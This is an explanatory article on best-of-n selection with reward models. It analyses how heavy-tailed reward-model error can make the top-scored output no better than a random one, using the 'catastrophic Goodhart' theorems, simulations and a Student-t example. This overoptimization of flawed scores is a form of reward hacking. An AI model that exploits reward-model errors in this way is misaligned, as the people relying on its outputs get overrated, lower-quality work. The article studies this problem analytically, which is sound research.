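# Heavy-tailed reward-model error and best-of-n selection

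## Best-of-n selection, reward-model error and heavy tails

Best-of-n selection, also called reranking, is a way to get better outputs from a language model without retraining it. A system draws n outputs for one prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The scores come from a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and an output and estimates how good the output is. An output can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, and a search through many candidates will find both good outputs and overrated ones.

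How the balance shifts as n grows depends on the distribution of the scoring errors, especially how often very large errors occur. If the errors have a heavy tail and are independent of quality, a limit theorem implies that the winner's average quality approaches that of an output picked at random as n increases without bound. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for real reward models at the values of n that people use. Understanding the dispute requires some probability theory, mostly about the largest of many random draws.

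### How reward models learn, and where people use them

The standard kind of reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI system, reads two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach a layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number. They fit that number to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired choices. If output a scores d points more than output b, the model puts the probability that an annotator prefers a at

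P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a score gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring output an 88% chance. Training fits the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, which is logistic regression on score differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). For the same reason, raw scores from such a model cannot be compared across prompts (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). This does not affect best-of-n, which only compares outputs for the same prompt.

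In mathematics and programming, a checker can often determine whether an answer is correct, so developers can train a reward model on correctness labels to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. An outcome reward model judges the finished solution, while a process reward model judges the intermediate steps. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) credits these two types of model with establishing the practice of scoring sampled solutions. Some newer systems prompt a general-purpose language model to score solutions without special training.

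Reward-model errors have several sources. Annotators disagree with one another and have biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model trained on such labels will overrate confident wrong answers. Correctness labels remove that problem, but the model still has to extrapolate to outputs unlike any in its training data.

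By 2026 best-of-n is in ordinary engineering use. Jacobson and colleagues call it widely used, and *Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling*, from Red Hat's documentation for a commercial AI platform, lists it as one of two procedures for getting better results from an unmodified model. Much of the recent research concerns agents, where a candidate is a whole attempt at a task rather than a single reply. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used Scout, a scorer with 4 billion parameters, to pick among several attempts at each task. The success rate was 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and 78.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. A single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, succeeded on 81.8% and 75.6%. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied the same idea to coding, robotics and medical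 tasks with a prompted language model as the scorer, and in *DiVeR* (2026) a robot samples several short sequences of movements and carries out the one that scores highest. Best-of-n is also used to build training data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies the common practice of building comparison data by pairing the best of n responses, marked as preferred, with another response from the same batch, marked as rejected.

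### Quality, error and score

Fix a prompt. Each output the language model might produce has a quality V, which is whatever the score is meant to measure. V might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it might be a point on some finer scale. The reward model gives the output a score S. The error X is the difference, S − V, so that

S = V + X.

This equation is true by definition for any reward model. Assumptions are needed only to describe how X behaves, for instance that it is independent of V or that its large values are more common than under a normal distribution.

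Let μ be the mean quality of the language model's outputs for the prompt. For tasks with right and wrong answers, μ is the success rate of a single attempt. Random selection, which returns one of the n outputs without using the scores, has expected quality μ for any n. This makes μ the natural baseline, because a selection rule whose expected quality is below μ does worse than generating a single output and uses more compute.

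### Tail classes

The upper tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) for large x, and it is light or heavy depending on how fast that probability shrinks as x grows. A light tail, such as that of the normal distribution, shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses this condition as e^(tx) · P(X > x) growing without limit for every t > 0. A distribution with P(X > x) = e^(−√x) is one example.

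Proofs usually need something slightly stronger. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

The chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a high level x is about twice the chance that a single draw does, which explains the 2. So under a subexponential distribution, the sum of two draws exceeds x about as often as the larger draw does, and an enormous sum is probably due to one enormous term. With normal draws, by contrast, a very large sum most likely comes from two fairly large terms of similar size. The log-normal distribution, in which the variable's logarithm is normal, is subexponential, as are practically all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use.

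Power-law tails, where P(X > x) shrinks like x^(−α), are heavier still. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. With index 3, doubling x divides the probability by 8, however large x already is. Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom also has a power-law tail, with index ν.

| Distribution | P(X > 10) | P(X > 20) | Tail | Limit type of the maximum |
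|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | light (bounded) | Weibull |
| Standard normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | light | Gumbel |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | light | Gumbel |
| Log-normal | 0.011 | 0.0014 | heavy, subexponential | Gumbel |
| Pareto, index 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | heavy, power-law | Fréchet |

### The size of the top score

The last column of the table comes from the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, the central result of extreme-value theory. The theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. This maximum tends to increase with n, so it is rescaled by subtracting a suitable centre and dividing by a suitable spread, both of which may depend on n. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges as n grows, and the limit is not a single point, then the limit is one of three types, up to shift and scale. The theorem is the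 counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages, but it is weaker because it does not guarantee that the rescaled maximum converges.

The Gumbel type, under which the chance of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)), arises from the normal distribution and many others with a fast-shrinking tail. The Fréchet type, exp(−z^(−α)) for positive z, arises from power-law tails with index α. The Weibull type, exp(−(−z)^α) for negative z, arises from distributions that have an upper bound and approach it in a regular way, such as the uniform distribution. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the theorem to study best-of-n and say that light tails lead to Gumbel and heavy tails to Fréchet. That description fits power laws but not the log-normal, which is heavy-tailed and has a Gumbel limit, so the limit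 type alone does not show whether a tail is heavy.

The maximum grows at very different rates across the types. The expected maximum of standard normal draws is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before. Under a Pareto distribution with index 3, every tenfold increase multiplies the typical maximum by about 2.15. The maximum of uniform draws gradually approaches the distribution's upper bound.

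### The quality of the output that holds it

The discussion so far concerns the size of the top score, but a user of best-of-n wants to know how good the top-scoring output is. That is a separate question with its own branch of statistics. When the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the r-th score is called the r-th order statistic, and the quality of the output with that score is called its concomitant. If the third of five outputs has the highest score, the concomitant of the maximum is the quality of the third output. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) names selection procedures as a main use of concomitants, especially where something linked to the quantity people care about is easier to measure than the quantity itself.

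The size of the top score can change without changing which output best-of-n selects. For example, if every score S is replaced by e^S, normal scores become log-normal and the top score becomes far larger, but the selected output stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed.

The optimizer's curse is the best-known case in which people confuse disappointment with loss. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favours estimates that happen to be too high. *Optimizer's curse*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest illustration. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate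 averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed on average but loses nothing by the choice, since the other two options are also worth zero.

Selection does better still when the options' true values differ. In a *Correction to* the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave new figures for three such options. At a separation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (originally given as 0.22), and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, against 33% by chance. At a separation of 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. A post on Columbia University's statistical modeling blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), makes the same point that a decision can be sound even when the estimate that comes with it is too optimistic. In the notation used here, the curse is a positive expected error X for the winner, while a loss of quality means that the winner's expected V falls as n grows, or drops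 below μ. The curse occurs with almost any imperfect score and is not evidence of a loss of quality.

### The normal benchmark

The simplest case in which one can calculate both is the one where V and S are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Write σ for the standard deviation of V. Joint normality means that V equals μ, plus ρσ times the standardised score (the score's distance from its mean in standard deviations), plus a remainder with mean zero that is independent of the score. Choosing by score does nothing to the remainder on average. It raises the standardised score from zero to M(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. So

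expected quality of the winner = μ + ρ · σ · M(n).

Pham (2020) states this formula in a paper on search algorithms, *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

With ρ = 0.5 and n = 100, the winner is on average 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.25, standard deviations of V above the mean, which is roughly the 89th percentile of all outputs. About 8% of winners are still below the mean. With a perfect score (ρ = 1), the winner's average would be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The textbook approximation M(n) ≈ √(2 ln n) is poor at this size. It gives 3.03 instead of 2.51, which would put the benchmark at 1.52 instead of 1.25.

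The curse is present in this case too, and it is large. Suppose that V has variance 1 and that X is independent of V with variance 3, so ρ is 0.5. At n = 100, the top score is about 5.0 above the average score, but only a quarter of that, 1.25, is quality, and the rest is error. At n = 1,000, the winner's expected error rises from about 3.8 to 4.9, and its expected quality rises from 1.25 to 1.62. With normal errors of this kind, the overestimate and the quality both keep rising as n grows.

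### The quantile identity

The benchmark depends on the strong assumption of joint normality, but a more general formula requires almost no assumptions. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of best-of-n on this formula in *Whether or Where?* and credit the groundwork to Khalaf and co-authors.

Each output has a quantile u between 0 and 1, the share of outputs for the same prompt that score lower. An output at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. If scores have no ties, a random output's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The calibration curve Q(u) is the expected quality of an output at quantile u. The average of Q over the whole range is μ.

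To find the winner's expected quality, start with the first candidate and call its quantile u. It wins if the other n − 1 candidates all fall below u. They are independent, so this has probability u^(n−1). The first candidate therefore contributes its expected quality times its chance of winning, averaged over u, which is the integral of Q(u) · u^(n−1). The other candidates contribute the same amount, and there are n of them in all:

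expected quality of the winner = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The derivation assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution, that scores have no ties and that mean quality is finite. It does not assume that error is independent of quality or that the tails have a particular shape. The normal benchmark is the special case in which Q(u) is μ plus ρσ times the standard normal quantile at u.

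The weight n · u^(n−1) gives the contribution of each score quantile u to the winner's expected quality. At n = 1 the weight is flat, and the formula returns μ. As n grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1. The probability that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 47% at n = 64 (Gui and colleagues round it to half). At the same n, about one winner in 850 comes from the bottom 90% of scores. As n tends to infinity, the winner's expected quality tends to the value of Q at u = 1.

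A reward-model flaw that affects only a small part of the score range can decide the outcome of best-of-n selection. In an invented example, outputs that score below the median are correct 40% of the time and outputs above it 80% of the time, except in the top 1%, where a flaw lowers the rate to 20%. The mean μ is 0.594. Without the flaw it would be 0.600, a difference that few evaluations would detect. The winner's chance of being correct peaks at 76% with six candidates. From 42 candidates on, the winner is less likely to be correct than a random output. Its chance of being correct is 52% at n = 64 and about 42% at n = 100, and it approaches 20% as n grows.

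A fall of this sort, a downturn, can only happen if Q itself falls somewhere. To see why, consider what one more candidate adds. It matters only if it beats the current leader, and then the expected quality changes by however much Q rises or falls between the leader's quantile and the newcomer's. The leader of n candidates lies below a given level u with probability u^n, and the newcomer lands above it with probability 1 − u. Adding up over all levels gives

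expected gain from one more candidate = ∫ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the small change in Q at level u, positive where the curve rises and negative where it falls. The weights are never negative. If Q never falls, no term in the sum is negative, and another candidate cannot lower the winner's expected quality. The converse does not hold, because a shallow dip in the middle of Q may leave no trace in the curve of quality against n. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve in n never has more turning points than Q has.

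The most important case is a Q with a single peak, rising up to some quantile p and falling after it, as in the invented example. The winner's expected quality then also has at most one peak as n increases. Dividing the expected gain from an extra candidate by p^n doesn't change its sign, and gives a change in Q at quantile u the weight (u/p)^n · (1 − u). As n grows, this weight shrinks for the rises in Q, which lie below p, and grows for the falls, which lie above p. The rescaled gain can therefore only go down, so once an extra candidate lowers the winner's expected quality, each further candidate lowers it again.

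## The case that heavy-tailed error makes selection no better than random

In the normal benchmark, a larger n always gives a better winner, even though the winner is also more overrated. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa argued that this result depends on the normal distribution and can fail completely without it. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Thomas and Kwa called it catastrophic Goodhart when strong selection on a flawed score leaves quality no higher than no selection at all. They then posted proofs in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and the 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues restates the two main results as its Theorems 5 and 6. Most of that paper is about reinforcement learning, but these two theorems are about picking outputs whose score clears a high threshold, which is close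 to what best-of-n does.

### One extreme term or two moderate ones

The argument depends on how V and X combine to produce a very high score. Suppose that they are independent standard normal variables and the score is their sum. A score above 10 could arise because both terms exceed 5, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. It could also arise because X alone exceeds 10, but the probability of that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, ten billion times smaller. Thomas and Kwa note that fewer than 1% of the normal draws that lie at least 4 standard deviations above the mean lie at least 5 above it. Each further increase in one term is less likely than the last, so very high scores nearly always come from high values of both, and selecting for them raises V along with X.

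If both terms instead have a Pareto distribution with index 3, the chance that both exceed 5 is 0.000064, and the chance that X alone exceeds 10 is 0.001, about 16 times larger. A very high score is therefore usually due to one large term. If V and X have the same distribution, the large term is the quality, V, half the time. If V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the large term is almost always the error, X, and the quality is an ordinary draw from the distribution of V.

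Thomas and Kwa illustrate the second situation with densities proportional to e^(−√|x|). When V has half the scale of X, the expected quality at very high scores returns to μ. For tails that decay like e^(−x^c), they put the boundary between the two patterns at c = 1, the exponential case. Both terms contribute to a high score when c is above 1, and a single term dominates when c is below 1.

### Theorem 5 and its assumptions

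Theorem 5 makes the heavy-tailed half of this argument precise. It has four assumptions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean μ.
- X is subexponential.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows.

The conclusion is that E[V | S ≥ t], the expected quality of an output whose score is at least t, tends to μ as t grows.

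The last assumption holds whenever quality has an upper limit, as with answers that are either right or wrong and ratings on a fixed scale. It also holds when quality is normally distributed and error has a log-normal or power-law distribution. If V and X both have power-law tails, the index of V has to exceed the index of X by more than 1.

The theorem's assumptions don't limit the overall size of the errors. A score could track quality almost perfectly across ordinary outputs and still satisfy them, as long as its rare large errors have the kind of heavy tail the theorem requires.

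Independence also ensures that selection cannot lower the expected true value below μ. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this in the answer to an exercise. For a fixed error x, a candidate clears the threshold when V ≥ t − x, and cutting off the low end of a distribution cannot lower its mean. Averaging over the possible errors preserves the inequality, so E[V | S ≥ t] is at least μ for every t. Under these assumptions, "catastrophic" therefore means only that the user loses what selection had gained and wastes the compute used to generate the extra candidates.

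### How the proof works

Write f for the density of V. The expected quality above the threshold is a weighted average,

E[V | S ≥ t] = ∫ v · f(v) · w(v) dv / ∫ f(v) · w(v) dv, with w(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

The weight w(v) is the ratio of an output's chance of clearing the threshold at quality v to its chance at quality 0. If the weight were 1 everywhere, the formula would return μ. With heavy-tailed error and a high threshold, the weight is nearly 1 wherever V usually lies. For example, with Pareto error of index 3 and a threshold of 10, an output of quality 1 is 37% more likely to clear than an output of quality 0, since it needs an error of 9 instead of 10. At a threshold of 100, it is 3% more likely. With standard normal error and a threshold of 10, it is about 15,000 times more likely.

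The rest of the proof deals with unusual values of V. Kwa and colleagues choose a boundary h(t) that grows with t, but so slowly that P(X > t − h(t)) / P(X > t) tends to 1. Such a boundary exists for every subexponential distribution. It splits the possible values of V into four regions.

The weight is less than 1 where V is below −h(t), the region of very poor quality. Since V also has a finite mean, this region contributes less and less as h(t) grows.

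The weight is uniformly close to 1 between −h(t) and h(t). As t grows, this region comes to contain almost all outputs, and its contribution to the numerator tends to μ.

When quality V is between h(t) and t − h(t), it is well above normal but not enough to clear the threshold alone, so the error X must be large too. Even if V had the same tail as X, the subexponential property would make the probability of this event negligible next to P(X > t). V's lighter tail makes it smaller by a further factor of t. The proof needs this extra factor because it has to bound the product of quality and probability, and quality in this region can be nearly as large as t.

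When quality V is above t − h(t), an output needs little or no error to pass the threshold t. Such outputs are far rarer than large errors, but each has quality of at least about t. Their total contribution to the average is of order t · P(V > t) / P(X > t), which goes to zero under the fourth assumption.

These last two regions are why the gap between the tails must be more than linear. Suppose X has tail index 2 and V has tail index 2.5. The share of selected outputs with exceptional quality then shrinks like t^(−0.5), while the quality of those outputs grows like t. Their contribution to the average grows like t^0.5, so average quality increases without limit even though a typical selected output is no better than a random one. Whether selection works therefore depends on whether quality is measured by the average or the median.

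### From a threshold to the best of n

Theorem 5 conditions on a score above a fixed threshold, whereas best-of-n returns the highest of n scores. The quantile identity connects them. Let A(u) be the average of the calibration curve Q between u and 1, which is the expected quality of an output whose score lies above quantile u. Integrating the identity by parts gives, for n of at least 2,

expected quality of the winner = ∫ A(u) · n(n − 1) · u^(n−2) · (1 − u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

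The factor multiplying A(u) is the density of the second-highest of n quantiles. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the outputs that score higher. Best-of-n is therefore threshold selection with the runner-up's score as the threshold. With 100 candidates, that threshold is on average at about the 98th percentile.

As n grows, the runner-up's quantile tends to 1, so the winner's expected quality tends to μ, as in Theorem 5. Independence still guarantees that best-of-n does no worse than random selection at any n. If quality varies and errors of any size are possible, the winner's expected quality is strictly above μ for every n above 1. It must then eventually fall back toward μ, so some finite n is best. The theorem does not determine how many candidates it takes to see this decline.

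Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n, with n from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each n. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. Under normal error, the winner's quality rose throughout. Under log-normal and Student-t errors with a standard deviation of 1, it rose and then declined, and in five of six combinations the decline began between 100 and 1,000 candidates. Under Lévy error, which has a power-law tail so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never gave a clear benefit. With 100 trials, the standard error at each point could be about 0.2, so the general shape of each curve is more reliable than the exact location of its peak.

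### Light tails and the case in between

Theorem 6 is the converse. It keeps the independence assumption and requires that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tend to zero, which means the tail of X must shrink faster than every exponential. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, E[V | S ≥ t] then grows without limit as t rises, however light the tail of V is. For any quality level c, outputs above c + 1 can reach the threshold with an error at least one unit smaller than outputs below c need. As t rises, the larger error becomes ever less likely relative to the smaller one, so the share of selected outputs with quality below c tends to zero.

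The condition excludes some light-tailed distributions. Under Laplace error with scale 1, for example, the ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) settles at 1/e instead of zero. If V is standard normal, the expected quality at high scores then levels off at 1, one standard deviation above the mean. As more candidates are added, the winner's expected quality therefore approaches 1 instead of falling back to the mean or continuing to rise.

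Gui and colleagues cover all three possibilities with one formula. They assume that quality is bounded and independent of the error, and they look at how steeply the error density p falls, as measured by −d ln p(x)/dx. For the common distributions this rate has a limit λ as x grows, and the expected quality of the very highest scorers is

E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

With normal error, λ is infinite and the winner's expected quality tends to the best possible quality. With Laplace error of scale b, λ = 1/b and the expected quality levels off between μ and the best possible. With Student-t, Pareto or log-normal error, λ = 0 and the expected quality tends to μ.

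The rate measures how much more probable the error becomes when one unit of a high score is attributed to quality instead of error. Suppose an output has a score of 50. Its error is 50 if its quality is 0, and 49 if its quality is 1. Under normal error, an error of 49 is enormously more probable than one of 50, so the score is strong evidence of quality. Under Laplace error with scale 1, the smaller error is e times as probable, and this ratio is the same at every high score. Under a power law, the two errors are almost equally probable, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

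### An answer that is right or wrong

The effect is easy to calculate when an answer is equally likely to be correct (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0). A correct answer with score s has an error of s − 1, and a wrong one has an error of s, so by Bayes' rule the odds that an answer with that score is correct are p(s − 1) / p(s), where p is the error density. The odds and the probability of correctness for each error distribution, with scale 1, are as follows.

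| Score | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom | Laplace error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 to 1 (75%) | 2.7 to 1 (73%) | 12 to 1 (92%) |
| 10 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 2.7 to 1 (73%) | 13,000 to 1 (99.99%) |
| 50 | 1.08 to 1 (52%) | 2.7 to 1 (73%) | 3 × 10²¹ to 1 (almost 100%) |

Under Student-t error, the chance that an answer is correct peaks at about 76%, at a score near 2.3, and falls at higher scores. An answer that scores 50 is therefore less likely to be correct than one that scores 3. A score of 50 occurs only about once in 110,000 outputs.

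Improving the reward model raises the limit when the error is Laplace, but not when it is Student-t. Reducing the scale of the Laplace error from 1 to 0.5 raises the plateau from 73% to 88%. Reducing the scale of the Student-t error, even by a factor of a hundred, raises the peak and delays the return to 50%, but the limit is still 50%.

Gui and colleagues tested the predictions in simulations with uniformly distributed quality, six levels of correlation between score and quality, and up to 512 candidates. Under normal error, quality kept rising as candidates were added, at all six correlation levels. Laplace error never produced a downturn. Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom produced a downturn at every correlation level, even 0.95.

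They also identify which errors can cause a downturn when error is independent of quality. If the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. For any other error density in the class they study, the curve falls somewhere for at least one distribution in which quality takes only two values.

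Heavy-tailed errors can determine the limit even when they are rare. Suppose that errors are normal for all but one output in a million, and that those rare outputs have Student-t errors. Normal errors are almost never very large, so nearly all outputs with high enough scores come from the rare group. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's expected quality returns to μ under such a mixture, however small the heavy-tailed share is. This strengthens the argument in principle, since it is hard to rule out every rare source of large errors. But we can learn little from the limit about ordinary use, where the candidates may never include an output from the rare group.

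### Score scales and bounded scores

Kwa and colleagues observe that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning. This does not work for best-of-n, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer passed the scores in the example above through an S-shaped function that keeps them between 0 and 1, the error X would become bounded, but each prompt would still have the same winner. The chance that the top scorer is correct would still tend to 50%.

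This does not contradict Theorem 5, because squashing the scores makes V and X dependent. The theorem applies to a reward model if some increasing transformation of its scores makes the error independent and heavy-tailed. A bounded output range therefore does not protect best-of-n, and heavy-tailed raw scores do not on their own show that a reward model has the problem.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when the scores' tails are no heavier than e^(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, which includes heavy tails when θ is below 1. This sounds contrary to the case made here, but it rests on a bound of order (ln n)^(1/θ) on the expected top score. The bound limits how high the score S can climb, and so how overrated the winner can be, but it places no lower limit on the winner's quality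 V. If quality is bounded and the error is independent with a tail that shrinks like e^(−√x), the top score stays within the bound while the winner's expected quality still returns to μ as n grows.

### When quality is heavy-tailed too

Some kinds of quality, unlike correctness, may have no upper limit. For example, a few research proposals might be worth thousands of times as much as a typical one. If V has a heavier tail than the error, the roles in Theorem 5 are reversed. An extreme score then almost always comes from extreme quality, and selection works better as n grows. If the gap between the tails is large enough for the reversed theorem to apply, the winner's expected error also returns to its ordinary mean.

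If both tails are power laws with the same index α, neither side wins outright. Write P(V > t) ≈ c_V · t^(−α) and P(X > t) ≈ c_X · t^(−α) for large t. A very high score has one enormous term, and the chance that this term is quality tends to

c_V / (c_V + c_X).

If both tails have index 3 and quality has twice the scale of the error, its tail constant is 2³ = 8 times as large, so eight in nine winners are truly exceptional. If quality has half the scale of the error, one in nine are. Average quality grows without limit in both cases because the exceptional winners are so good. Scale matters more for tails like e^(−√x), where halving the scale of quality reduces the share of exceptional winners to zero, as in Thomas and Kwa's illustration.

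Yano and colleagues reach a similar formula by comparing the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers. If both have power-law tails with index α, and the correct answers' scores have c times the scale of the incorrect ones', their theorem implies that the winner's chance of being correct tends to

μ · c^α / (μ · c^α + 1 − μ).

They call this a critical phase and expect it to be very rare, since with normal scores it occurs only when correct and incorrect answers have identical score distributions. But it is the usual case when the error is independent and follows a power law. The score distribution for correct answers is then the one for incorrect answers shifted by a constant, and a shift does not change the scale of a power-law tail. So c equals 1 and the formula gives μ, which agrees with Theorem 5. If correct answers have the wider score distribution, c is above 1 and the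 limit is better than random, even though the overall score distribution is just as heavy-tailed.

Thomas and Kwa had in mind using an AI system to write research on AI alignment, the problem of making such systems act as people intend, and keeping the documents that human judges rate highest. The quality of these documents is unbounded. For this selection to work, the judges' errors must not be heavy-tailed if the value of a document is light-tailed. If the value is heavy-tailed, the errors must not have a much heavier tail than the value. Since nobody knows whether the value is light-tailed or heavy-tailed, they recommend looking for an evaluator with light-tailed errors.

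They also say that real errors will not be independent of quality. Ambitious plans, for example, probably vary more in value and are harder to judge, while a formal proof may be both excellent and easy to check. The 2024 paper does not claim that current reward models have heavy-tailed error, since the measured scores looked light-tailed. The argument so far describes only what follows if error is independent and heavy-tailed.

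### The fall described through correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach much the same dividing line by a different method. They examine the correlation between score and quality among outputs in some top fraction of scores. Their weak Goodhart's law holds when this correlation is near zero, which makes pushing for higher scores useless, and their strong version holds when it is negative, which makes doing so harmful.

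In their simplest case, quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and error is exponentially distributed. Beyond a certain threshold, the correlation is exactly zero and expected quality stays constant, at 0.90 when the mean error is 0.1 and 0.58 when it is 1. Gui and colleagues' formula gives the same values.

With power-law error, expected quality rises at first, then drops sharply and ends at 0.5, the mean with no selection. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot, this happens even though the error's standard deviation is 1/256 that of quality, which puts the overall correlation between score and quality above 0.99999.

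Their explanation adds to the four-region proof by showing how selection can favour worse outputs. A power-law error that exceeds a high level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. With index 2.5, errors above 10 average 16.7, and errors above 9 average 15. Among outputs that score at least 10, those with quality 0 need an error above 10, so their average score is 16.7. Those with quality 1 need an error above 9, so their average score is 15 + 1 = 16. The worse outputs therefore have the higher average score, and picking the highest score favours them.

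El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to work out how selective one can safely be. They advise against keeping less than the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99, and less than about half at 0.9. These figures deserve caution because the derivation applies only to power-law error and assumes that the error is very small, which a correlation of 0.9 does not imply.

The correlation between score and quality within the selected group can also mislead as a measure of whether selection works. When quality and error are both normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that this correlation falls slowly to zero as the selection threshold rises, which they class as a very weak Goodhart's law. Expected quality still rises with the threshold. The correlation falls because the selected scores lie closer together, so differences in score account for less of the variation in quality.

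They incorrectly state that when quality and error both follow power laws, the correlation becomes negative whenever quality has the lighter tail. Their formula for tail indices less than 2 apart contains a constant that they describe as positive, but it is negative when the gap is below 1. With index 3 for quality and 2.5 for error, for instance, the correlation is positive. The corrected formula changes sign at a gap of exactly 1, which is also where Theorem 5 begins to apply.

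They could not analyse log-normal error mathematically. Their numerical calculations showed quality rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, but they warned that the computation might be unreliable. Theorem 5 shows that the second rise cannot last. Log-normal error is subexponential and quality is bounded in their setup, so expected quality has to return to 0.5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which error and quality are dependent and selection drives quality down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the form of this dependence can determine the outcome. When error and quality are independent, the limiting behavior may appear only under very strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave quality a power-law tail with index 6 and error one with index 2.5, and the strong effect appeared only among roughly the top one in four million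 scores.

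## The case that best-of-n stays better than random at practical sample sizes

One response to the limit theorem accepts it but disputes its relevance. The winner's expected quality does return to μ as n grows, but best-of-n stays better than random selection at any practical n. An effect that appears only among the top one in four million scores hardly matters to someone who draws 64 candidates. Two facts support this response: the gain from selection shrinks slowly under heavy-tailed error, and a finite n limits how far best-of-n can move from the original model.

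### How fast the gain disappears

Gui and colleagues derive the rate for an error with a power-law tail of index ν, assuming that quality is bounded and independent of the error. For large n,

expected quality of the winner − μ ≈ (ν + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) · Var(V) / s(n).

Here Var(V) is the variance of quality, Γ is the gamma function (which extends the factorial to non-integers), and s(n) is the level that one error in n exceeds. Since s(n) grows like n^(1/ν), the gain over random selection approaches zero from above, shrinking like n^(−1/ν).

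The ratio (ν + 1)/s(n) measures how strongly a top score still favours good outputs. Under a power law, an error one unit smaller than a large error s is more probable by a factor of about 1 + (ν + 1)/s, so an output that is one unit better is more likely to have produced a given top score by the same factor. The formula includes Var(V) because favouring better outputs achieves more when outputs differ more in quality. The top score of n candidates lies near s(n) but varies from batch to batch, and averaging over that variation contributes the factor Γ(1 + 1/ν), which is between 0.88 and 1 for any ν above 1.

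In the earlier example, answers are equally likely to be right or wrong, and the error is Student-t with scale 1 and 3 degrees of freedom. The variance of quality is 1/4, which cancels the factor ν + 1 = 4, so the gain is about 0.893/s(n). One error in 100 exceeds 4.54, so the formula gives a gain of 19.7 percentage points at n = 100. That is too high, because Gui and colleagues find that the exact gain is 81% of the formula's value at n = 100, 95% at 1,000, 99% at 10,000 and 99.8% at 100,000. After this correction, the selected answer is correct 65.9%, 58.3%, 54.0% and 51.9% of the time at those four sample sizes.

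Each tenfold increase in n divides the gain by about 2.15, and it would take roughly 650,000 candidates to bring the winner within one percentage point of random selection. For an index of ν, halving the gain takes about 2^ν times as many candidates, or 8 times as many when ν is 3 and a billion times as many when ν is 30.

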